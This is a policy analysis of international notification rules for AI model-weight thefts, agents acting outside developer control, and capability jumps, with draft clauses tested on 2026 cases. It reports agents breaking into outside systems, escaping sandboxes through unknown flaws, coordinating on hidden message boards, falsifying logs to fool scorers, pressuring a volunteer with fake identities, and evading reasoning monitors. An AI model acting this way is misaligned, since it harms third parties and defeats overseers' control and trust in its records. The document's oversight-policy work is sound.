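In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

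In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began telling customers the next day (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). Its first public notice, on 9 October, mentioned no sign that anyone had reached customers' models (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). On 24 October an intruder entered its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November, 34 days after it discovered the misuse of its credentials. The early October breach had exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

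None of the three is known to have involved a model with a tested dangerous capability. This is weak evidence of how often such thefts happen, because developers might not detect or disclose them.

### Which models should count

Training compute is the easiest test to apply, because a developer knows before any theft whether it used more than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must review this definition every year and consider whether developers can apply it in advance and whether outsiders can verify the result. But compute is a poor guide to danger. The largest LLaMA model took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about one two-hundredth of the threshold, and a small model trained for one dangerous skill could also fall below it. California also counts the original training run when a company adapts an existing model, so a firm that makes minor changes to a large public model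 might cross the threshold even though a thief could download almost the same model for free.

A test of dangerous capability tracks potential harm more closely than a compute test does. Gomez and colleagues would cover a model "whose unmitigated capabilities pose a significant uplift in misuse risk". "Unmitigated" is the right word because a thief can try to remove the safeguards, so testers should measure the model without them. "Significant" is likely to cause the kind of disagreement that focal points had over "serious". Drafters can avoid this by deciding which models qualify before any theft happens. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and a model could be added to the list of covered models on the day it crosses one. A compute test is still useful as a backstop because some developers will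 set their thresholds too high and some models will underperform in tests.

A model's lead over the best openly released model is the best measure of what a thief gains, but it is the hardest to apply right after a theft. Rankings change with every release, and a developer that wanted to stay silent could usually find a benchmark on which an open model scored higher. The lead works better for deciding when to take a model off the list. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that open models are narrowing China's gap with the United States, so listed models could lose their lead quickly. LLaMA would have lost its lead within five months, when Meta released a stronger successor that anyone could download.

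Outside reviewers could make this comparison every six months, and a model would stay on the list until they removed it. A developer that could remove its own model would be most tempted to do so just after a theft. The reviewers should compare models on the capability that put the model on the list, because an open model may match the listed model in everyday use and still lag far behind in an area such as biology.

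| Leak | Theft that causes injury (SB 53) | Over 10^26 operations | Tested dangerous capability | Ahead of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | No | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Fireworks, 2026 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |

The lead test catches the most leaks, but it is not necessarily the best test, because neither the LLaMA leak nor the Mistral leak required an urgent response from other governments. A list based on compute and tested capability would have left both out, which in hindsight would have been correct.

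### What counts as a theft

A rule limited to confirmed theft would have let Fireworks wait until November to notify. Its first notice may have been honest, since an intruder with valid credentials looks much like an ordinary user. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, a Fireworks customer, says its alerts never fired when an attacker read driver's licence data using credentials Uber had given Fireworks. If someone without permission was able to read the weights, the developer should therefore have to notify unless complete logs show that no copy was taken.

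Gomez and colleagues also exempt cases in which the developer has confirmed containment. This exemption needs a strict test, because the developer will want to believe it has contained the theft, and recovering one server does not prove that no other copies exist.

Failed theft attempts should stay off the list. Large developers can expect them regularly, and a blocked attempt leaves no copy for other states to look for. If an attempt nearly succeeded, the criteria test can be used to decide whether other countries should be notified.

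SB 53 refers to "unauthorized access" to weights, which describes an outside hacker better than an insider. Meta had approved researchers to download LLaMA, and the Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, so whoever leaked the weights in each case probably had permission to open the files. A notification trigger should depend on whether the weights reached a person or place that the developer had not approved. This would also cover a model that copied itself.

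Partial copies need a rule too, because a thief may take a model in pieces over several weeks. A thief could evade a limit based on file size by compressing the model first, so the rule should measure the share of the weights taken and add up separate transfers. The term "incomplete models" in the Fireworks case is also ambiguous. In the two Chinese-language reports, one phrase suggests that the files held only part of a model's weights, and the other that the models had not finished training. A model near the end of training can be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished one, so it should go on the list as soon as its training run crosses the compute threshold.

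### Objections to compulsory reports

Nobody can recall stolen or leaked weights, but other states can search for copies on servers within their borders and warn hospitals and other likely targets about what the model can do. These measures help much less if the notice arrives months later.

Another worry is that thieves might learn from a report what they have stolen. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a financially motivated criminal group, and that Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Such thieves could take a valuable file without knowing it, and a public notice would prompt them to look again. A confidential notice carries much less risk, and a thief who set out to steal a particular model would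 already know what they had.

A report could also reveal a security weakness before anyone has fixed it. But other developers may have the same weakness, and they would benefit most from an early warning. The first notice can leave out how the weights were stolen, since other states mainly need to know that someone has an unauthorized copy, roughly when it was taken and what the model can do.

Governments may also fear that a report will look like an accusation, especially if the weights went to a server in a rival country. But the rule need not require them to say who did it, just as the International Health Regulations do not require countries to know the cause of an outbreak before reporting it. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms do not require a firm to identify its attacker either.

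American agencies have already gone much further than a confidential notice. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA publicly named six China-based companies that they said had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation should not fall under this trigger, because no weights leave the developer and there is no copy to find.

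The risk that a rival government will try to obtain the copy is harder to address. It is a good reason to disclose the server's location only to the host country, and to withhold it even from the host if the host is the rival. Limiting the notice this way would make it less useful for containing the theft, but it could still help likely targets prepare.

### A draft clause

1. A developer must notify its national authority within 72 hours of finding evidence that weights of a listed model have reached a person or place it has not approved. Evidence includes any period in which someone without permission could read the weights, unless complete logs show that no copy left. The authority must notify other states.
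2. A model goes on the list when its training passes 10^26 operations, or when tests without safeguards show that it crosses a published danger threshold. It stays there until a scheduled review removes it. Models that anyone may download are exempt.
3. A copy counts if it contains at least a tenth of the weights, in any format and over any number of transfers.
4. The duty applies whether an outsider, an employee, a customer or an AI system moved the weights, and whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The notice need not say who was responsible.

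The 72-hour limit comes from New York's law. The one-tenth threshold is a guess at a share of the weights large enough to exclude stray fragments, and engineers should test how much a thief could do with a smaller share.

Suppose one of the affected Fireworks customers was a developer that kept a listed model there. Fireworks finds the misused credentials on 6 October and tells the developer the next day. Because the model is already on the list, nobody has to debate whether it is dangerous. The credentials may have let the intruder read the weights. Fireworks has seen no sign of a copy leaving, but it lacks the complete logs needed to rule that out. The developer must therefore notify by 10 October, 30 days before Fireworks disclosed that the breach had exposed models. If the logs later prove that nothing left, the developer can withdraw the notice.

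This assumes the developer learns of the incident promptly. Notion, a Fireworks customer, says Fireworks notified it of the incident on 2 November and told it four days later that intruders might have reached customer data. A developer in Notion's position could follow the clause exactly and still notify other states almost a month late. The clause therefore needs a fifth point requiring any company that stores or runs a listed model for a developer to report suspected access to that developer within 24 hours.

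## AI agents acting outside their developer's control

An AI agent that oversteps its limits is usually still running on computers that its developer or tester controls, so staff can normally switch it off and read its logs, which they cannot do with a stolen copy of a model. These incidents range from a nuisance to an attack on another company. Requiring notification of every one would overwhelm officials, but requiring it only once nobody could stop the agent would have missed every such incident in 2026.

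The serious cases in this range are usually called "loss of control", but official definitions conflict. The EU Code of Practice defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control" (*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a bill by two American senators that would cover any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the bill's definition but not the Safety Report's, because OpenAI shut the agents down. Officials could argue either way under the Code's definition.

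Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They warn that without such distinctions officials may raise false alarms over minor events. Every known incident of 2026 would probably be a deviation. The scale suits long-term planning, but on the day of discovery nobody knows how much harm an agent has done, so a trigger has to depend on facts that staff can check at once.

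Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers some evidence about which facts people can agree on. Bouke classified 22 documented agent incidents, and a second reader separately answered three of the questions from the same reports. The two agreed 86% of the time on whether several agents had worked together, 77% on whether the agent had stopped by itself, and only 55% on whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. The disagreements on the last question arose mostly because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". A trigger should not depend on that question. It should also not depend on the agent's intentions, because investigators may need months to tell an accident from deliberate resistance to control. That distinction matters later, when choosing a response, and *AI Loss of Control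 Incident Management* (2026) recommends different responses to the two.

### Four grades of misbehaviour

Staff can usually classify an event by finding out whose system the agent acted on, whether that system's owner had allowed the action, and whether the operator has stopped every copy of the agent. The operator is whoever runs the agent, such as a developer, a testing firm or a customer.

| Grade | Test | Example | Message to other countries |
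|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The agent does its task badly but stays within its limits | An agent orders the wrong part | None |
| Internal breach | The agent gets past a limit, but only on the operator's own systems | OpenAI's agents took administrator rights over an internal software store in June | An alert, if others may have the same weakness |
| Outside breach | The agent breaks into, alters or attacks someone else's system without the owner's permission | The attack on Hugging Face | Notification of the countries affected |
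| Loss of control | The operator cannot confirm that it has stopped every copy | No known case | Escalation to all participating states |

A malfunction can still do great harm, but then the harm is the reason to report it, and a general test for incidents can cover it.

Companies in other countries may have the same weakness that led to an internal breach, even though their governments have nothing to contain. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely used program for storing software packages. OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, about one of them on 6 July. An alert could have told other users that agents were already exploiting such flaws. Failed attempts should not trigger an alert, because agents make too many of them. Bouke cites a study in which agents ran into a blocked action in 33% of 2,051 trials under strict permissions.

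An outside breach in another country should always require notification, because the victim may not have noticed it and only that country's officials can easily reach the victim. If the agent has stopped, the message can be for information only. The test leaves out some unpleasant behaviour. For example, Gomez and colleagues classify as an alert a case in which an agent publicly defamed a volunteer who had rejected its code. The test excludes this case because the agent broke into nothing and the volunteer already knew.

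Only loss of control clearly meets the three-condition test for the always-notify list. Gomez and colleagues would escalate whenever a developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system or a network of agents. The word "confirmed" is useful because it means a developer that is unsure has to report. Read literally, however, the wording covers every model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot shut down other people's copies. The duty to notify should therefore apply only to agents that the organisation runs itself.

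### What "at scale" could mean

Drafters who think a single outside breach is too low a threshold may want to require misbehaviour "at scale", but they would then have to decide what to count.

Anthropic's first review found that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, ten million similar runs would include about 425 break-ins. The estimate is fragile even for similar runs, because four of the six came from one test against one company. The rate also depends on which records are counted. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, the total was seven such runs, or one in 69 million. At that rate, fewer than one break-in would be expected in ten million runs. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that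 rate, agents would take unauthorised actions in about 820,000 of ten million runs.

None of these figures predicts what happens when customers use a product. Anthropic's models were told to break into something, and they ran without the usual filters and monitoring in environments wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic later found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents. Task difficulty matters too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Bouke calculates that agents were 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks on their improvised message board as one that models had solved. Customers rarely set impossible hacking tasks, but they do give agents real passwords and internet access. The rate of breaches could be far lower in products than in tests, and the total could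 still be large.

The ranking of the 2026 cases also depends on how scale is measured. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, far more than in any other case. The British test had the highest rate, one run in 12, but AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's first three incidents may have affected the most organisations. They involved at least three, and as many as 17 if each of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package had a different owner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into accounts at two other services, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs.

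The number of organisations and countries affected is the best measure for a trigger, because officials can use it to work out whom to warn. The rate is better for comparing developers, or one developer's models over time, as long as everyone counts the same kind of run. Gomez and colleagues would escalate any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries. This rule is easy to check, but it could have led to a joint international response to Anthropic's package, which was online for only an hour. Also requiring that the breach still be under way would avoid this.

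### Shared faults and teams of agents

Suppose an update gives a popular agent a flaw that leads it to breach an outside system in one run in 23,500, and customers start a million runs a day. There would be about 43 breaches a day, perhaps in a dozen countries, and each would look like a minor local matter. Only the developer, or an authority that sees all the reports, could recognise that they came from a single fault. Breaches with the same cause should therefore count as one event, and the first should trigger the notice.

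This has already happened on a small scale. Irregular built the environments for Anthropic's four cases and also ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into companies, as Bouke's list shows. The cases date from January, April, May and July. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents with the same technical cause if they happened within about 30 days of each other, which would leave the January case on its own. Counting the 30 days from discovery would be better, since the companies discovered or disclosed most of these cases between late July and September.

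If each of *N* agents in a team has the same independent chance *p* of causing a breach, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,200 agents and a *p* of one in 23,500, the chance is about 5%. But the formula fails once agents share what they find. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that 533 agents were active on the message board while the attack on Hugging Face was growing, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Once one agent had found a way in, hundreds could use it. The number of agents involved is therefore a poor indicator of the number of separate faults.

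Drafters also cannot rely on agents to report one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

### A draft clause, tested on 2026

1. An organisation that runs an AI agent must notify its national authority within 72 hours of finding evidence that the agent, without the owner's permission, got past an access control on someone else's system, changed data there, or sent malicious code to anyone outside. The agent's apparent intentions do not matter, nor does it matter if the agent later stopped.
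2. The authority must notify each state where an affected system or its owner is based. It must notify all participating states if it cannot identify those states, or if the affected system distributes software to users abroad.
3. The authority must ask all participating states for a joint response if the organisation cannot confirm within 24 hours that it has stopped every copy, or if a breach is still under way in two or more countries.
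4. If an agent gets past a control designed to contain it but stays on the organisation's own systems, the organisation must tell its authority within 72 hours. The authority must alert other states if organisations there may have the same weakness.
5. Breaches with one cause count as one event. The 72 hours start when any employee or contractor has the evidence.

The table applies the clause as if every country concerned had adopted it.

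| Incident | Evidence found | Notice due | Other countries told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal breach | 5 July at the latest | 8 July | Alert to all, about Artifactory | August |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | All, because users everywhere download models from it | 16–21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian government statistics portal | 11 August | 14 August | Australia | 24 September |
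| OpenAI, German website | Not public | 3 days after discovery | Germany | Early September |
| Anthropic, malicious package | 24 July | 27 July | All, because the package site serves users everywhere | 30 July |
| Anthropic, two other July cases | 24 July | 27 July | Where the companies are based | 30 July |
| Anthropic, January case | August | 3 days after discovery | Where the victims are based | September |
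| AISI, British test | 28 July | 31 July | All, because users everywhere download software from GitHub | 4 August |
| Meta and Google | Not public | 3 days after discovery | Where the companies are based | August–September |
| Anthropic, US government websites | Not public | 3 days after discovery, if Claude got past an access control | None | 9 October |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | About two months later | None | None | October |

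The clause would have made little difference to the Hugging Face notice, since OpenAI went public two days before the deadline. It would have helped more in the Australian case. Bouke records that the agent reached the portal on 18 June, OpenAI detected this on 11 August and the public learned of it on 24 September. The clause would have required a notice 41 days before the public found out. Press reports have questioned whether the agent hacked anything. Bouke lists an exposed password as part of the cause, which would meet the test, but reading public pages would not.

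The rule on internal breaches might have mattered most. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory. A notice would have been due 72 hours later, on 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The deadline could arguably have been earlier, because around 26 May a team inside OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the message board's significance even in early July. If the 72 hours started only when senior managers understood what had happened, companies with poorly informed managers would have longer to report.

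An early notice might not have stopped the test. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to the message board, and they decided that the test could continue. A foreign official with a one-page summary would probably not have judged better. But the notice could have helped JFrog's other customers and Hugging Face, since agents had already used leaked passwords for Hugging Face's site in May.

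AISI was running models that belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows why the duty has to fall on whoever runs the agent. The most serious action was trying to slip malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, but the agent had already sent the code to an outsider, so the clause applies. The false tip to the Philadelphia police falls outside the clause because the agent used a form open to anyone. The tip called for a prompt apology, but other governments did not need to know about it.

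### Proving that an agent is under control

An operator has to show that no copy of an agent is still acting. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory system offline, revoked the agents' passwords and blocked the weaknesses it knew of. It resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board out of folder names, and by the end of 9 July an agent had reached the internet through another unknown flaw. The model behind the new board had been in training while the first board existed, so deleting the old notes may not have been enough.

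Agents can also leave things behind on other people's systems. In the British test, one agent left accounts and files on GitHub that later agents found and reused. An operator should therefore confirm that every copy has stopped only after ending the runs, cancelling the passwords and removing whatever the agents left on outside systems.

Logs are the main evidence, and agents may be able to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. All the changes were small, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they aimed to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Operators need at least one set of records that agents cannot access, such as network traffic. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers also keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Finding the cause of an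 incident requires more evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and rerun the models. Such an investigation could take months, so the first notice cannot depend on it.

Many developers monitor agents by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the 2026 incidents, and they would have missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation and the monitor did not flag this as false. Live monitors that block dangerous actions caught the behaviour reliably. Models also leave some of their reasoning out of the text, and the more they leave out, the less a monitor has to read. A trigger should therefore depend on what an agent did. If reports fall in a few years' time, that might only mean that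 companies can see less of their models' reasoning.

An agent stopping by itself is weak evidence of control. Anthropic's research model ended its attack after concluding that the target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from various points, it usually continued the attack. In the January case, the command to abort the task failed, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Monitors could treat such attempts as a warning, and operators should make sure the stop command works.

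### Does the trigger punish developers who look hardest?

Anthropic found its four cases because it chose to search. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer. If every discovery leads to a notice, legal costs and press coverage, companies have a reason to search less. This is a serious objection to any duty triggered by discovery.

The best reply is to make the search compulsory as well. Regulators could require every frontier developer to check the records of all runs in which an agent might have reached the internet, including runs by outside contractors, and to report each quarter how many it checked, even if it found nothing. They could then distinguish a company that searched millions of records and found no breaches from one that searched none. Officials should publish breach counts only alongside the number of runs searched. Otherwise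 Anthropic, with four known cases, would look worse than a company with one known case and no review.

A required search can still miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did, and a company less willing to report breaches could set its filters to find few. Regulators could test a search by planting a few fake breaches in the records and counting how many it finds. They would have much more trouble monitoring customers who run openly released models on their own computers, where there may be no logs to search.

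## Sudden jumps in AI capability

A capability jump is harder to define in a rule than the theft of a model or an agent breaking into a company, because nothing has gone wrong. A developer trains a model that turns out to be much better at something than people expected. Nobody has been hurt and nobody has broken a law, but the new model may be able to find software flaws or help make a weapon in ways that no government has prepared for.

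The International Health Regulations offer a precedent for reporting an event because of what it might lead to. Countries must always report a single human case of a new influenza subtype, even if the patient recovers and infects nobody, because few people would be immune if the virus began to spread. The rule is easy to follow because a laboratory can identify the subtype and check whether it already circulates in people. Reporting a case also lets other countries start testing for the virus and working on a vaccine.

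AI capability has no equivalent of influenza subtypes. Models improve gradually, the best one changes every few months, and whether a result is surprising depends on what people expected. Drafters could define a jump by the computing power used to develop a model, by a danger level in the developer's own safety rules, by a departure from the forecast trend, or by the share of AI research that AI does. The events of 2026 are a good test of all four definitions.

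### A compute threshold

The European Union already has a trigger of this kind. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for systemic risk, or after the company learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

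Companies have to reserve hardware long before they use it, so the European Commission (2025) expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts. If a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 April, its notice is due by 15 March, before the model exists. The developer must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

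Defining a jump by compute gives more warning and leaves less room for argument than any of the other definitions. But compute is a poor guide to a model's skill, just as it is to the danger of a stolen model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. A company that has already notified the Commission of a model therefore seems to have no duty to notify again when further training makes the model much better.

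The threshold is also outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so, although it has the power. Under the Commission's guidelines, the level that counts as "most advanced" changes over time, but the threshold has stayed the same. A higher threshold would lead to fewer notices but could miss models that developers train more efficiently.

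In 2026 this trigger would have required a notice for nearly every frontier model. Officials would have known that a large model was coming, but not that it would be exceptional.

### A danger level that the developer sets

A trigger could instead apply when tests show that a model has crossed one of the danger thresholds that large developers already publish under California law. Recipients would then know which dangerous capability to prepare for, which they could not learn from a compute figure.

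One event in 2026 clearly fits this trigger. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a model that rating, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). A notice would have been due by November. It would have been far more useful if OpenAI had been required to send it when the test results came in rather than when the model went on sale.

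The weakness is that developers choose the tests and interpret the results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little risk through automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The conclusion may still have been right, since Anthropic later reported that AI led less than 1% of its research that month. But such a survey could easily miss a later rise in that share.

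Outside testers could reduce this problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so developers can evidently let an outsider test unreleased models. To get earlier notice, the EU is also considering requiring companies that signed its Code of Practice to forecast when a future model may exceed the highest risk level that any of their models has reached, according to dig.watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The Commission may pool the forecasts across the industry, which would hide each company's plans.

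### A departure from the trend

This definition is closest to what most people mean by a sudden jump, but choosing what to measure is difficult. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, seem to show such a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

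A rule requiring notice after a 50-point rise would have applied to this model, but by then anyone could read the score online. The rule would also trigger too many notices. Researchers design such tests to be too hard for current models, so scores start near zero and any later success looks sudden. A new test also has no earlier trend to compare a score with. A change of setup raised the same model's score by 30 points, and a foreign official could not learn from either score what to guard against.

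Pretraining loss, which has a longer record, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among when it guesses the next piece of text, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

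Suppose a rule had required a company to give notice once its models were a year of normal progress ahead of the old trend line. The gap between the old and new trend lines grows by 0.156 − 0.022 = 0.134 a year, so it reaches 0.022, a year's progress at the old rate, after about two months. OpenAI would have had to report in April, seven months before it published the data.

That date depends on hindsight, however, because nobody could have located a February break until several later models confirmed it. Before 2026, the same rule would also have produced a false alarm and a miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 had a loss similar to GPT-5.5's, a much later model. GPT-4.5 would probably have set off the trigger because it was large, while o3, which had a much higher capability score, would not have.

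People also disagree about what the 2026 break means. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. A trigger can work without resolving this disagreement, but a government that receives the notice will want to know whether the faster pace will last, and the developer may not be able to say.

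Whether a jump appears also depends on the choice of trend line. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a recent entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), attributes this to OpenAI alone and finds a similar break for Anthropic only in late 2025. An industry-wide line would therefore show a jump in 2024 where Anthropic's own line shows none. Epoch AI also looked for the 2024 acceleration in four separate measures and found none in one of them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress several times and got different trends depending on which models the line included.

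Even if regulators agreed on a trend line, they would have to decide whether to update it. If they kept the old line, every OpenAI model since April would require a notice, and the notices would soon become meaningless. If they redrew the line to include recent models, progress at seven times the old pace would count as normal and require no notice.

### The share of research that AI does

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI. The institute calls the growing delegation of AI research to AI systems "AI R&D automation". Full automation, with no human intervention, is often called recursive self-improvement. The institute warns that the resulting speed-ups could outpace developers' ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards.

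A trigger based on this share would track a likely cause of future jumps and would still work if tests stopped being informative. That is a real prospect, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills involved are also getting harder to measure.

The most recent figures come from the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to the British prime minister, dated 29 November and published by the government the next day. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to ai-monitor's summary, each OpenAI researcher directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute as writing that there were "no known methods"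 for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

If Anthropic's share grew at a steady rate, it passed 10% in July or August. A notice then would have reached governments about three months before the letter. A rule covering research "without people" would have produced no notice in 2026, because people still set the priorities and judged the results. Such a rule would apply only once it was too late to prepare.

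The share is easy to manipulate, however. A company could name an employee as the leader of a project that agents carry out, and outsiders could not easily check. The published figures are also not comparable, because Anthropic reported who led the work while OpenAI reported hours of agent time. Regulators would need a common definition before they could set a threshold.

### What each trigger would have produced

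| Trigger | Notice required in 2026 | When | Use to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Nearly every frontier model | Before or during training | Low: no sign of which model is exceptional |
| Developer's own danger level | GPT-6.2 Astra, for self-improvement | November at the latest | Fair: names the skill, but may arrive late |
| 50-point rise on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Low: the score was public |
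| One year ahead of the old loss trend | OpenAI | About April, with hindsight | Fair: early, but does not name a danger |
| AI leads 10% of research | Anthropic; OpenAI unknown | Probably July or August | Fair: warns of faster progress to come |
| Research with no human involvement | None | – | None |

All the triggers except the compute one depend on information about models that the public cannot use. For example, OpenAI's chart included an internal model with a lower loss than any it had released, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. A rule that applied only after release would miss the months in which a company's own staff and agents are using its best model. The Commission's guidelines help by counting a model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run, but it is less clear that the EU's duty covers a model that a developer never intends to sell.

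### Secrecy and the fear of helping rivals

A notice could speed up competitors by revealing how the developer achieved the improvement, or simply by showing them that they are behind and should hurry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that publishing loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz) but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

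Anthropic was more cautious at first. It let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI suspected that the missing evidence included loss figures. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. If Calvin was right, the company had withheld this kind of information a month earlier.

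The two companies' openness suggests that disclosing a single number does limited damage and that the method is what needs protection. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk without the redacted evidence, so a trusted reader can see the details and report only the result.

Rival governments are a bigger problem than rival companies. If every state were notified that one company had pulled far ahead, intelligence services would learn which company to steal from, and a government might speed up its own programme in response.

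A trigger could also change how companies train models. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A trigger based on loss would give companies the same incentive, although a confidential notice would burden them much less than a limit.

### Does capability belong in an incident rule?

The argument for confidential notification is that defenders need time. The length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete was doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to the institute's figures in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). At a doubling time of five months, a model that only keeps to the trend and that a developer keeps in-house for three months could complete tasks about 50% longer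 than the best models had managed when it was finished. A notice three months before release would let national cybersecurity agencies look for the flaws that such a model could find. Britain reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks developers to be open about what they know, as part of a proposed international agreement.

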